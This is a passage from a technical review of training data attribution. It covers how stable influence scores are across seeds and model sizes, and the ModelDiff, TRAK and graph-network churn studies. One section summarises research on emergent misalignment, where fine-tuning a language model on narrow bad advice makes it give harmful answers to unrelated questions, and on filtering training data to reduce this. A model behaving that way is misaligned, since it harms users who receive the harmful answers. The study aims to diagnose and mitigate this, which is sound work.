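Results look very different for self-influence, a training point's influence on the model's output for that same point. Researchers use it to find mislabelled or unusual examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) computed it for 6,920 sentences from film reviews, the training set of the SST-2 sentiment task. The rank correlations between three seeds were 0.98 to 0.99. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) changed the initialisation, data order and batch size together, and compared two runs on each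 of two larger tasks, question answering and German-to-English translation. The rank correlations were 0.73 to 0.95, and the highest-scoring tenths of the training examples overlapped by 41% to 88%, depending on the task, method and layers used.

The contrast probably comes mainly from the formula. When the output is the loss and the query is the training point itself, both gradients are the same vector g, and the influence score is −gᵀH⁻¹g, which cannot change sign if the Hessian has only positive curvature. Influence on another query combines two different gradients, so it can be close to zero or have either sign. For example, suppose that the Hessian is the identity matrix and that a training point's gradient is (3, 0.5) in one run and (3, −0.5) in another. Its self-influence has size 9.25 in both runs, but its influence on a query whose gradient is (0, 1) in both runs is −0.5 in the first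 and +0.5 in the second.

Self-influence therefore largely measures how badly the model fits a point, and unusual examples tend to be hard in every run. Easy examples also add to the agreement between runs. Zheng and Jiang report that many sentences had a score of zero, and the same easy sentences are likely to score near zero whatever the seed. But near-zero losses make scores for influence on a query agree less between runs. A network that tells 0s from 1s almost perfectly has tiny gradients on most of its training points, so small random changes can alter how those points rank by influence.

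Stable self-influence is thus weak evidence about influence on queries, and models with similar self-influence scores can still disagree on many predictions. In the question-answering task, Bejan and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the models' self-influence scores, yet one of the two models was right and the other wrong on 8.6% of test questions.

The inverse Hessian also explains part of the contrast. Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed gradient products and influence functions on the same task with the same kind of network, and the two scores differ only in the inverse Hessian and in sign. Including the inverse Hessian lowered the correlation between runs from 0.78 to 0.02. They inverted the exact Hessian with damping, and noticed that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. Bejan and colleagues used either TracIn, which has no inverse Hessian, or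 a method that keeps only 30 directions of large curvature, so neither method amplifies directions of low curvature in the same way. The inverse Hessian does not explain why the leave-one-out effects were unstable, since they don't involve a Hessian.

The starting point of training matters too. Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained language model and froze the word embeddings and the first four of its six layers, so their three models shared most of their parameters. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a rough measure of how much starting from a pretrained model might reduce the differences between runs. They retrained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds per half, and compared how much the output on a query varied with the seed and with the choice of data. The median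 ratio of seed variance to data variance across queries was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two pretrained language models that they fine-tuned. The tasks and architectures also differed, so pretraining may not be the whole reason. For the image classifier, the seed affected the output on a typical query more than the choice of which half of the dataset to train on, and a single training point has a far smaller effect than half a dataset.

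Influence rankings vary less between runs when they cover larger units of data and broader behaviours. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 small synthetic tasks and scored each whole task's influence on average performance over 22 real datasets. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85 across variants with different seeds and checkpoints. Averaging over the examples within each task and over many queries cancels much of the noise, but the resulting scores don't explain any single prediction. The scores were also somewhat accurate. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest scores and retraining lowered ROC-AUC, a measure of how well the model separates classes, by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5%.

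How much a score varies between runs can depend heavily on how it weights its comparisons. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) compares Shapley values with Banzhaf values. Both average the change in model performance when an example is added to different subsets of the training data, but Banzhaf values give every subset equal weight. When the randomness of training made the measured performance noisy, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values.

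### How reliable is a difference between two scores?

Influence differences can be unreliable even when the scores themselves are fairly stable. Vary and colleagues treat the output of an attribution method as a signal that stays the same from run to run plus noise that changes with the seed, and the same model works for influence scores. When we scale the scores for one query and one training procedure to have variance 1 over the training points, the reliability r is the part of this variance that comes from the signal, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. If the noise is independent between runs, r is also the expected correlation between the scores from two runs.

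Now let procedures A and B have equally reliable scores, and let c be the correlation between a run of A and a run of B. The noise in the two runs is unrelated, so c comes only from the signals. The variance of the influence differences is 1 + 1 − 2c, and the part of it that comes from the signals is r + r − 2c. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the reliability of the difference:

(r − c) / (1 − c).

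With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the reliability is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If we retrained both models with new seeds, we would expect the new influence differences to have a correlation of only 0.5 with the old ones, compared with 0.8 for each procedure's own scores. Subtraction removes the signal that the two procedures share but keeps the noise from both, so the differences are least reliable when the procedures use their data in similar ways.

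Averaging each procedure's scores over several seeds raises the reliability. With E runs per procedure, the variance of the noise falls to 1/E of its original value while the signal stays the same. A difference with reliability D for single runs then has reliability

E·D / (1 + (E − 1)·D).

The table shows the result when r = 0.8 for single runs.

| Correlation c between the procedures | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 20 runs each |
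|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes two runs that differ only in their seed. Both runs have the same signal, so c equals r, and their influence differences are entirely noise in this sense. A new pair of seeds would give an unrelated list of differences, and averaging doesn't help because there is no difference in signal to recover.

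The averaging formula also applies to one procedure's scores, with r in place of D. If influence function scores have a correlation of 0.023 between runs, about 170 runs would have to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.8. More may be needed in practice. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared average scores from two separate sets of 20 models, varying both the initial parameters and the data order. Their results for the digits are below, next to the formula's predictions.

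| Score | Correlation, single models | Predicted for averages of 20 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Product of final gradients | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| TracIn, exact | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The formula accurately predicts the gain from averaging over seeds for scores that were already stable, but overestimates it for the others. One possible reason is that each correlation in the table is an average over 200 queries. If some queries have stable scores and others have almost pure noise, averaging over seeds improves the stable scores, which have the least room to improve, and does little for the noisy ones. Estimating reliability separately for each query of interest is therefore safer.

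The reliability of the influence difference can also be estimated directly, without requiring the two procedures' scores to have equal variance or equal reliability. This takes two runs of each procedure, with a different seed for each of the four runs. Subtracting the scores of B's first run from those of A's first run, and doing the same for the second runs, gives two lists of influence differences. The correlation between the lists estimates the reliability of the difference. In other settings, Vary and colleagues estimated noise from the differences between pairs of runs, and used as few as two runs to predict how accurate the average of a larger number would be. Their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured rank correlations, although a noisy version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five runs. Those correlations were averages over hundreds or thousands of queries, so a single query will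 usually need more runs.

Some large differences in the list can be noise even when the list as a whole is highly reliable. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2, and the averages over five runs of each procedure differ by 3 for some training point. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.26, so a difference of 3 looks convincing for a point chosen in advance. But in a dataset of 50,000 points, about 900 would show a difference at least that large through noise alone, if the noise follows a bell curve.

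### What averaging over seeds removes

When A and B come from different procedures, averaging influence scores over many runs changes what the comparison measures as well as how precise it is. A procedure's average score for a training point is the rate at which the procedure's average output changes as that point gains weight. Subtracting B's average score from A's therefore gives the rate at which the gap between the two procedures' average outputs changes. Averaging also removes effects peculiar to a single run, as a comparison between procedures requires.

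But someone may want to explain the peculiarities of a single run. Suppose that A's procedure gives a scan a 70% probability of showing a tumour on average and B's gives it 60%, but the two models in use give 45% and 80%. The gap, A minus B, is +10 percentage points on average and −35 for these two models. A training point that widens the average gap pushes A's output up relative to B's, which would bring these two models' predictions closer together. If the models are two runs of one procedure, the averaged difference approaches zero as the number of runs grows, however much the two models disagree.

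Explaining why two particular models' predictions disagree requires those models' own influence scores, including all the variation specific to their seeds. These scores don't show that the same training points would matter after retraining.

An average also doesn't show how often an effect occurs. Panda and colleagues give the example of two harmful training points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average effect is the same, but only the second point has an effect that varies between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses such cases by predicting how the whole distribution of outputs across runs depends on the training data.

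## What have comparisons between training procedures and model sizes found?

Koh and Liang found a case in which two models give the same answer for different reasons, and the random seed is unlikely to explain the difference. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. One was Inception v3, a pretrained neural network in which they retrained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. The other was a support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel that compares images by the distance between their pixel values. Both training problems are convex, so new seeds would give practically the same two models.

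An SVM and a neural network both correctly classified a test image of a fish. In the SVM, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost no influence. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less in the neural network. The network's two most helpful training images shared the distinctive features of a clownfish, while the SVM's two resembled the test image only superficially.

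Some of the training images that most helped the network classify the fish query were dogs. The formula for logistic regression shows how this can happen. A training point with the opposite label pushes the query towards the right class if its similarity to the query, after adjustment by the Hessian, is negative. Giving more weight to a dog image whose features in the network are very unlike the query's therefore makes the network more confident that the query is a fish.

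Koh and Liang compared the two models' patterns of influence for only one query, and they did not subtract one model's scores from the other's. The differences would have meant little, because each model's scores measured influence on a different loss. The scores also cover only the 1,800 dog and fish images. They leave out the pretraining data that gave the network its features, and those features may be the biggest difference between the two models.

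### How ModelDiff compares two training procedures

Shah and colleagues extend the comparison from one query to a whole test set. They use a seven-step method, ModelDiff, to look for a feature that models trained with procedure A use but models trained with procedure B do not.

1. Train thousands of models with each procedure, each on a random half of the training set, and record every model's margin for the correct class on every test image.
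2. For each procedure and test image, fit a datamodel to these margins, with one weight per training point and a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero.
3. Scale each datamodel to unit length.
4. From A's datamodel for each image, subtract its projection on B's datamodel for the same image, which leaves a remainder.
5. Run a principal component analysis on the remainders. This finds the weighted combinations of training points along which the remainders vary most from one test image to another.
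6. For each combination, collect the test images whose remainders align with it most closely, and look for a feature that they have in common.
7. Add that feature to other test images and measure how much the predictions of each procedure's models change.

Suppose there are three training images: a spider on a web, a spider on bare ground and a salamander. For a test image of a spider on a web, the scaled datamodels are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B. The projection of A's datamodel on B's is (0, 0.8, 0), and subtracting this from A's datamodel leaves (0.6, 0, 0). Both procedures rely on the spider on bare ground, but only A relies on the spider on a web. If many test images leave a similar remainder, the principal component analysis will pick out the training image of a spider on a web, and the matching test images will probably contain webs.

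ModelDiff uses datamodel weights in place of influence scores. Each weight is the average effect, over many training runs, of including a point in a random half of the data, so ModelDiff compares training procedures rather than two particular models.

The last two steps depend on someone noticing the right feature. Shah and colleagues show that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can help. They used it to find the words that fit a group of test images better than they fit other images from the same dataset. The words included "yellow" and "lemon" for a group in which they had noticed yellow birds, and "florists" and "faces" for a group in which they had noticed people in the background.

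### What the explained-variance gap guarantees

A principal component analysis always returns some combination of training points, even if A and B barely differ, so Shah and colleagues add a check. Let u be one of these combinations, with a weight uᵢ for each training point. Let Θ_A and Θ_B be the two procedures' tables of datamodels, with one row per test image. The explained-variance gap is

Δ(u) = ‖Θ_A u‖² − ‖Θ_B u‖².

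It is large and positive if u matters a lot in A's datamodels and little in B's. In the example, u = (1, 0, 0) gives 0.6² − 0² = 0.36.

Their proposition connects this number to retraining. At first, every training point has an even chance of being in the training set. The chance for point i then changes to (1 + uᵢ)/2, so points with positive weights appear more often and points with negative weights less often. This changes each procedure's average output on each test image. If these changes are squared and summed over the test images, A's sum minus B's is proportional to Δ(u). If the weights in the example were the original ones, the spider on a web would go from being in half of the training sets to all of them, which would raise A's average output by 0.3 and leave B's unchanged.

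The proof assumes that the datamodels predict the outputs perfectly, but real datamodels only approximate them. It also assumes that the weights are in their original units. If the weights were scaled to unit length, the result would apply to outputs rescaled separately for each image and training procedure.

Squaring also discards the sign, which is a more serious limitation for explaining disagreement. Suppose the image of the spider on a web has a weight of 0.6 in A and −0.6 in B. The explained-variance gap is then zero, although always including that image would push the two outputs apart by 0.6. Subtracting projections has the same weakness, as noted earlier, so ModelDiff can miss a training point that pushes the two procedures' outputs in opposite directions.

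### Three pairs of procedures

Shah and colleagues applied ModelDiff to three common choices in training. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each added feature changed the models' confidence in a class, averaged over all test images and 500 models per procedure.

| Procedures compared | Added feature | Class | Change, first procedure | Change, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
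| With and without augmentation | Spider web | Spider | +15 | +1 |
| With and without augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| From scratch and pretrained | Yellow patch | Landbird | +12 | −4 |
| From scratch and pretrained | Human face | Landbird | −1 | +4 |
| Low and high training noise | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 | +9 |
| Low and high training noise | High-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7 | +2 |

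The size of each effect depends on how strong the added pattern is. For example, Shah and colleagues report that a web at 30% opacity produces a rise of 11 points with augmentation and still only 1 point without it.

The first comparison used photographs of 17 kinds of animal. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images (augmentation) raised accuracy from about 82% to 89%, but also made the models rely more on webs and polka dots. Allowing smaller crops strengthened both effects. A plausible reason is that a small crop can cut out the spider and leave an image of a web labeled "spider".

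The second comparison used models trained to tell land birds from water birds. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy from 64% to 89%. It stopped the models from relying on yellow as a sign of a land bird, but made them rely on human faces in the background. A smaller pretrained network reacted to both features much as the larger one did, which suggests that pretraining, not network size, caused these changes.

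The third comparison varied the learning rate and batch size on CIFAR-10. Models trained with a low learning rate and large batches, which make training less noisy, were less accurate (89% against 93%). The group of dog images had no obvious common feature at such a low resolution, so Shah and colleagues used a form of influence difference. For each training image, they summed the absolute values of its datamodel weights over the group, once for each procedure, and subtracted one total from the other. The images that stood out were black-and-white ones from other classes, which led to the hypothesis about black-and-white texture. But because they used absolute values, a training image that helped under one procedure and hurt equally under the other would have scored zero.

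Adding a web to test images shows that models trained with the two procedures respond differently to webs. Testing whether the training images with webs caused this difference would require retraining the models without those images. The results also do not show how often ModelDiff finds a real feature, because Shah and colleagues chose which combinations to follow up. In the augmentation comparison, they chose the second and fifth.

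It is also unclear how much of the disagreement these features explain. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis after dropping every test image on which the two procedures usually predicted different classes. Five of the six combinations of training points hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98 to the originals, and the one for human faces had a similarity of 0.74. ModelDiff therefore finds differences even among images on which the procedures agree, as Koh and Liang did with their fish image. To explain a disagreement, we would also need to know whether the feature changes the predicted class on images where the procedures disagree.

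### A cheaper way to estimate the effects

The augmentation comparison used 240,000 trained networks, but Shah and colleagues found that fewer would probably be enough. On the bird task, datamodels fitted on 5,000 models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with those fitted on 50,000. Even so, few researchers could train a large network 5,000 times for each procedure.

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, needs only a handful of trained models. It approximates a network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the output. A random projection compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, and a standard formula for logistic regression then estimates the effect of removing each training point. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match the accuracy of datamodels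 on image and text classifiers while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. They also repeated the augmentation comparison and recovered the spider-web result with about a hundredth of the computation.

### Do small and large models respond to data in the same way?

A model's size can affect its use of training data less than its training procedure does. Shah and colleagues compared datamodels on CIFAR-10 by cosine similarity. The datamodels of a network trained with high noise were closer to those of a narrower network trained with high noise than to those of the same network trained with low noise.

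Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each of ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles, and four were selections from a larger pool. They measured every model's loss on six test sets to find out whether the datasets that were good or bad for a small model were also good or bad for the largest one.

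The small models' losses mostly tracked the largest model's closely. R² measures the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a straight-line fit to the small model's loss accounts for. For models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest, R² was 0.99 on two test sets, 0.97 on two others, 0.89 on a fifth and 0.65 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, tracked the largest poorly on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but well on the other four test sets. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, some small models scored no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked the large model's closely.

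The gap between the two models' losses can change even when R² is high. Suppose the large model's loss is always twice the small model's loss, minus 5. R² is then 1, but a new dataset that lowers the small model's loss by 0.2 lowers the large model's by 0.4, so the gap changes by 0.2. Every influence score in the large model would be twice the small model's score, so the influence differences would be as large as the small model's scores, even though both models rely on the same data.

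The agreement can also hold for individual queries if the change in the data is large enough. Khaddaj and colleagues picked four CIFAR-10 test images at random and, for each, removed different groups of training images, such as up to 10% of the images most similar to the query, or 25% to 75% of its class. They retrained a narrow network and one eight times as wide on each reduced dataset and averaged the margins over eight runs. For all four images, the two networks' margins were roughly linearly related across the datasets.

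### Rankings of single training points agree much less

The same researchers used TRAK to score 80 million pieces of pretraining text by their influence on the overall performance of models of three sizes. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores for different sizes.

| Models compared | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million and 350 million parameters | 0.22 | 0.09 |
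| 350 million and 760 million parameters | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 125 million and 760 million parameters | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how well two sets of scores for the same model size agree, so noise could explain much of this. Even if models of two sizes responded to the data identically, their scores would have an expected correlation of only √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. For example, reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 would give 0.22, the same correlation as in the first row for LAMBADA.

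Results for image classifiers suggest that noise in the scores matters. On CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues compared TRAK scores from networks of eight widths. Scores from the narrowest network correlated weakly with those from all the others, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.26. Scores from the network of standard width correlated almost as well with those from a network eight times as wide (0.57) as with those from one twice as wide (0.60). If the difference in size were the main cause of disagreement, the correlation should have fallen more between those two comparisons. The pattern is closer to what we would expect if narrow networks have noisier scores.

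Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, provide the missing baseline in a different setting. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful text makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned models from several families on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, then asked each model 44 general questions. To compare models, they scored each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a gradient representing misaligned answers.

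Scores from two seeds of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. This drop is too large to be explained by the noise between seeds. If each model's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the earlier formula gives a reliability of 0.5 to 0.71 for the influence differences on car advice, so about half or more of their variation should recur with new seeds.

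Stable scores can still be wrong, as the experiments on gradient cosines showed, so Paulo and colleagues also retrained the models on filtered data, using 12 combinations of seed and data order for each test. OLMo 3 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on the career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. (These figures come from influence functions with EK-FAC, and the cosine scores worked almost as well.)

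Scores from most other models still had some effect when used to filter OLMo's training data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores. Retraining a Qwen model and a Llama model gave the same result. Scores from a model in the same family did not reliably work better. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14B model's scores worked best on the 7B model, but had only half the effect of the 7B model's own scores.

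The design may exaggerate the differences because it computes the gradient for misaligned answers from text that each fine-tuned model wrote itself. Two models' scores can then differ because their answers differ, even if the models would respond to a training example in the same way. The retraining tests are less open to this objection because they measure every filtered model's misalignment on the same questions.

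### Why whole datasets can agree when single examples do not

Khaddaj and colleagues found both patterns, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. On LAMBADA, R² across whole datasets was 0.97, even though the small model in that test was smaller than any in the table above. The highest rank correlation for single pieces of text in that table was 0.28. All the models that Paulo and colleagues tested also became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, so the whole dataset had a similar effect on them.

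Adding up many small effects can produce this pattern. Suppose that examples from some sources raise both models' outputs by 0.1 on average, and examples from equally many other sources lower them by 0.1. Each example also has a separate random effect on each model, with a standard deviation of 1, and these effects are unrelated between the models. The correlation between the models is then about 0.01 across single examples. But in a dataset of 1,000 examples from one source, the average effects add up to 100 or −100, while the random effects mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 32. The correlation across such datasets is about 0.91.

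The kind of data also affects how much models appear to differ. Khaddaj and colleagues used ten datasets, including scientific articles, books and computer documentation, which differ in ways any language model would detect. Paulo and colleagues ranked examples within a single kind of bad advice. Without large differences between sources, the characteristics of each model account for more of the remaining variation.

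This also explains how a small model can help choose a large model's training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used scores from each of their three sizes to select roughly a tenth of a pool of text, then trained the model with 760 million parameters on each selection. Every selection gave much better results than random ones, though the benefit was smaller when the model used for scoring had used a quarter of the compute or less. A rank correlation of 0.16 is enough for the small model's selection to help. If the scores follow a bell curve, the small model's top tenth of texts would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on its own scores and 0.28 above the mean on the large model's, which adds up over millions of texts.

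A small model can be a good guide to which data will help a large one even if the influence differences between them are mostly noise. Selecting data this way relies on what the two models have in common, which is removed when one model's influence scores are subtracted from the other's.

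## Do unstable predictions show larger influence differences?

If influence differences explain why two models disagree, they should be larger where the models disagree than where they agree. Roth and Liebig (2023) ran the most direct test in *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks* and found almost no relationship. But their metric, also called Influence Difference, compares how strongly parts of the input affect two models' predictions, not how training points affect them.

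Roth and Liebig studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the prediction for a paper depends partly on the papers linked to it. The graph Influence Difference measures whether two networks rely on the same neighbours.

### How the metric works

Take one network, a node i that it classifies, and a neighbour j of that node. Write z_a for the logit of class a on node i, and x_b for feature b of the neighbour. The neighbour's influence is the sum of the absolute gradients over all classes and features:

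G(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b |∂z_a/∂x_b|.

Dividing by the total for all the node's neighbours turns these influences into shares that add up to 1. If a neighbour has the share s_A in network A and s_B in network B, the relative difference between them is

|s_A − s_B| / [½ · (s_A + s_B)].

The relative difference is zero when the shares are equal and has a maximum of 200% when only one network responds to the neighbour. The graph Influence Difference is the average over neighbours and nodes. For example, if three neighbours have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in B, the relative differences are 100%, 0% and 133%, and their average is 78%.

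The average counts weak neighbours as much as strong ones. Shares of 0.01 and 0.03 differ by 100%, just like shares of 0.2 and 0.6, although the first neighbour hardly affects either prediction. Absolute gradients also leave out direction, so a neighbour that pushes A towards a class and B equally strongly away from it is counted as having the same influence on both.

Measuring influence on logits can also make two networks look different when their predictions are identical. Adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can depend on the input, which changes the gradients but not the probabilities. Suppose that a node has two neighbours with one feature each, x₁ and x₂. Network A's logits for two classes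 are x₁ + x₂ and 0. Network B adds x₁ to both, so its logits are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁. The margin between the classes is x₁ + x₂ in both networks, so they give identical probabilities for every input. But the neighbours' shares are 0.5 and 0.5 in A and 0.75 and 0.25 in B, so the graph Influence Difference is 53%. It would be zero if the shares were computed from the gradient of the margin.

### What the experiment found

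Roth and Liebig trained small graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, on six datasets, with five sets of initial parameters for each dataset. They repeated the experiment with graph convolutional networks, which calculate these weights from how many connections each node has. The third column of figures gives the correlation between a node's graph Influence Difference and its stability, which is 1 if two networks predict the same class for the node and 0 otherwise.

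| Dataset | Churn, attention | Graph Influence Difference, attention | Correlation with stability, attention | Churn, convolutional | Graph Influence Difference, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 32.2% | 48.8% | 0.01 | 32.2% | 47.8% |
| Photo | 26.3% | 98.8% | 0.03 | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| WikiCS | 19.3% | 75.7% | −0.02 | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| Computers | 46.3% | 104.9% | 0.05 | 71.4% | 64.6% |
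| Physics | 13.3% | 75.5% | −0.03 | 13.6% | 29.1% |
| PPI | 10.5% | 76.6% | not computed | 10.7% | 19.2% |

The correlations were all close to zero, whereas they would have been clearly negative if unstable predictions had larger differences. For the attention networks, the correlations imply that the average graph Influence Difference of stable and unstable nodes differed by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation on any dataset. The convolutional networks had similar correlations, from −0.06 to 0.00.

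Logit differences that do not affect the probabilities may explain some of the large values, but probably not all. On PPI, a dataset of proteins, each of the 121 labels has its own yes-or-no output, so adding the same amount to every logit does change the probabilities. The attention networks still had a graph Influence Difference of 76.6% on this dataset.

A correlation near zero could also come from a poor measurement. The metric includes only direct neighbours, although a three-layer network also uses nodes two and three steps away. Differences between weak neighbours also add noise, which pulls the metric's correlations towards zero.

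The networks were also unusually unstable. On Computers, a graph of Amazon products, the attention networks were only 65.2% accurate and had 46.3% churn. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 80.9% and churn of 9.0% for 50 attention networks trained on the same graph. The relationship between influence and stability might be different in these more stable networks.

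Work on other kinds of data also suggests that predictions and their apparent reasons can vary separately. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different input gradients, except very close to the boundary between classes. Their proof takes an unrelated function and, within each region that has a single label, adds a constant that makes the function's sign match that label. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, so the new classifier keeps the gradients of the unrelated function.

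Black and colleagues also compared 24 networks per dataset that differed only in their seed. On a dataset of seizure recordings, at least two networks disagreed on 6.0% of test inputs, but the five features with the largest gradients overlapped by 12% between networks, no higher than the 14% overlap between different inputs in the same network. On the Adult census data, the networks disagreed on slightly more inputs (8.7%), yet the top five features overlapped by 83%.

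### The redundancy hypothesis

Roth and Liebig attribute their result to redundancy. In their view, retrained networks rely on different features for all nodes, but a prediction changes only if those features lead to different classes. For example, if a paper cites ten others, all about databases, it matters little which ones a network relies on, but if five are about machine learning instead, the predicted label can depend on which ones the network uses.

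The idea comes from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), in which Allen-Zhu and Li develop a theory of "multi-view" data, where several features can each identify a class. According to the theory, a network learns only some of these features, and its initial parameters affect which ones. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the argument as saying that the features learned first are enough to classify most of the training data, and that the network memorises the remaining examples because there are too few to teach it more features.

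Redundant features cannot be observed directly, so Roth and Liebig used the mix of labels among a node's neighbours as a substitute. They measured the mix by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of neighbours with each label. Entropy is zero if all the neighbours have the same label and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Its correlation with stability was negative on all five datasets, from −0.06 on Citeseer to −0.28 on Physics, so predictions tended to be more stable for nodes whose neighbours had less mixed labels. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in stability. With convolutional networks, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.22.

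However, low entropy does not always mean redundancy, because a node with a single neighbour has an entropy of zero but no second source. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that the nodes in the most sparsely connected parts of a graph had the least stable predictions on all seven of their datasets. Counting such nodes as redundant could weaken the correlation.

Difficulty could also explain why some predictions are more stable than others. A node whose neighbours all share its label is easy to classify, so most runs will get it right and therefore agree. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that groups of nodes with higher accuracy had lower churn, and that accuracy explained much of the difference in churn between central and peripheral nodes. To separate redundancy from difficulty, a study would have to compare nodes that networks classify equally accurately but that have different numbers of useful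 neighbours. Deleting some of a node's useful neighbours would be a more direct test, because if redundancy makes a prediction stable, removing them should make it less stable.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) also consider redundancy as a reason why similar networks can have different explanations. They trained graph networks to predict a car's next action from a traffic scene and kept the 32 that performed best. They then ranked the input features by importance in each network and used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure agreement. The average was 0.07, barely above the 0.03 expected from 32 random rankings. The networks shared fewer of their most important features when they correctly identified the road user that caused the action, which fits the idea that easy cases offer several sufficient clues. But W for the full ranking rose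 to 0.14 on correct predictions, which is evidence against it.

That rise is hard to interpret because fewer networks contribute to it. The value expected by chance is one divided by the number of rankings, so if only seven of the 32 networks were right about a scene, random rankings would average 0.14. Spieker and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the networks have more capacity than they need and can represent the same function in many ways.

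### Do differences in influence cause churn?

Roth and Liebig attribute churn to networks using different features. The redundancy hypothesis makes this compatible with correlations near zero. For example, suppose a node has two neighbours, each providing evidence of +1 for one class or −1 for the other. Network A weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and network B weights them 0.1 and 0.9.

| Evidence from the neighbours | A's output | B's output | Prediction gap | Graph Influence Difference |
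|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 160% |
| +1 and −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 160% |

The networks disagree only on the second node, and the disagreement comes from weighting its neighbours differently. The graph Influence Difference is the same for both nodes because it leaves out the direction of each neighbour's evidence, so it cannot predict which label will flip. Multiplying each difference in weight by the neighbour's evidence and adding the results would give the exact gap, which is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the first node and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the second.

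Roth and Liebig use the first case to prove that zero churn does not imply a low graph Influence Difference. (Their proof gives a value above 200%, because it adds the two neighbours' terms where the definition averages them, but the conclusion still holds.)

The example shows how differences in influence could cause churn, but it doesn't show that they do. Comparing the two kinds of network suggests that other causes matter too. The convolutional networks had a lower graph Influence Difference on every dataset, often by half or more, but their churn was never lower. Their lower accuracy could explain this on most of the datasets. On Physics, however, they were more accurate (90.0% against 86.9%) and their graph Influence Difference was less than half as large, yet churn was practically the same.

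A shared cause could also produce both kinds of variation. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues found that varying the initial parameters generally produced the least overlap in important features and the most disagreement between predicted labels. They compared features only where two models predicted the same class, so their results do not show whether the overlap is smaller when the labels differ.

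### Training a student to match a teacher's influences

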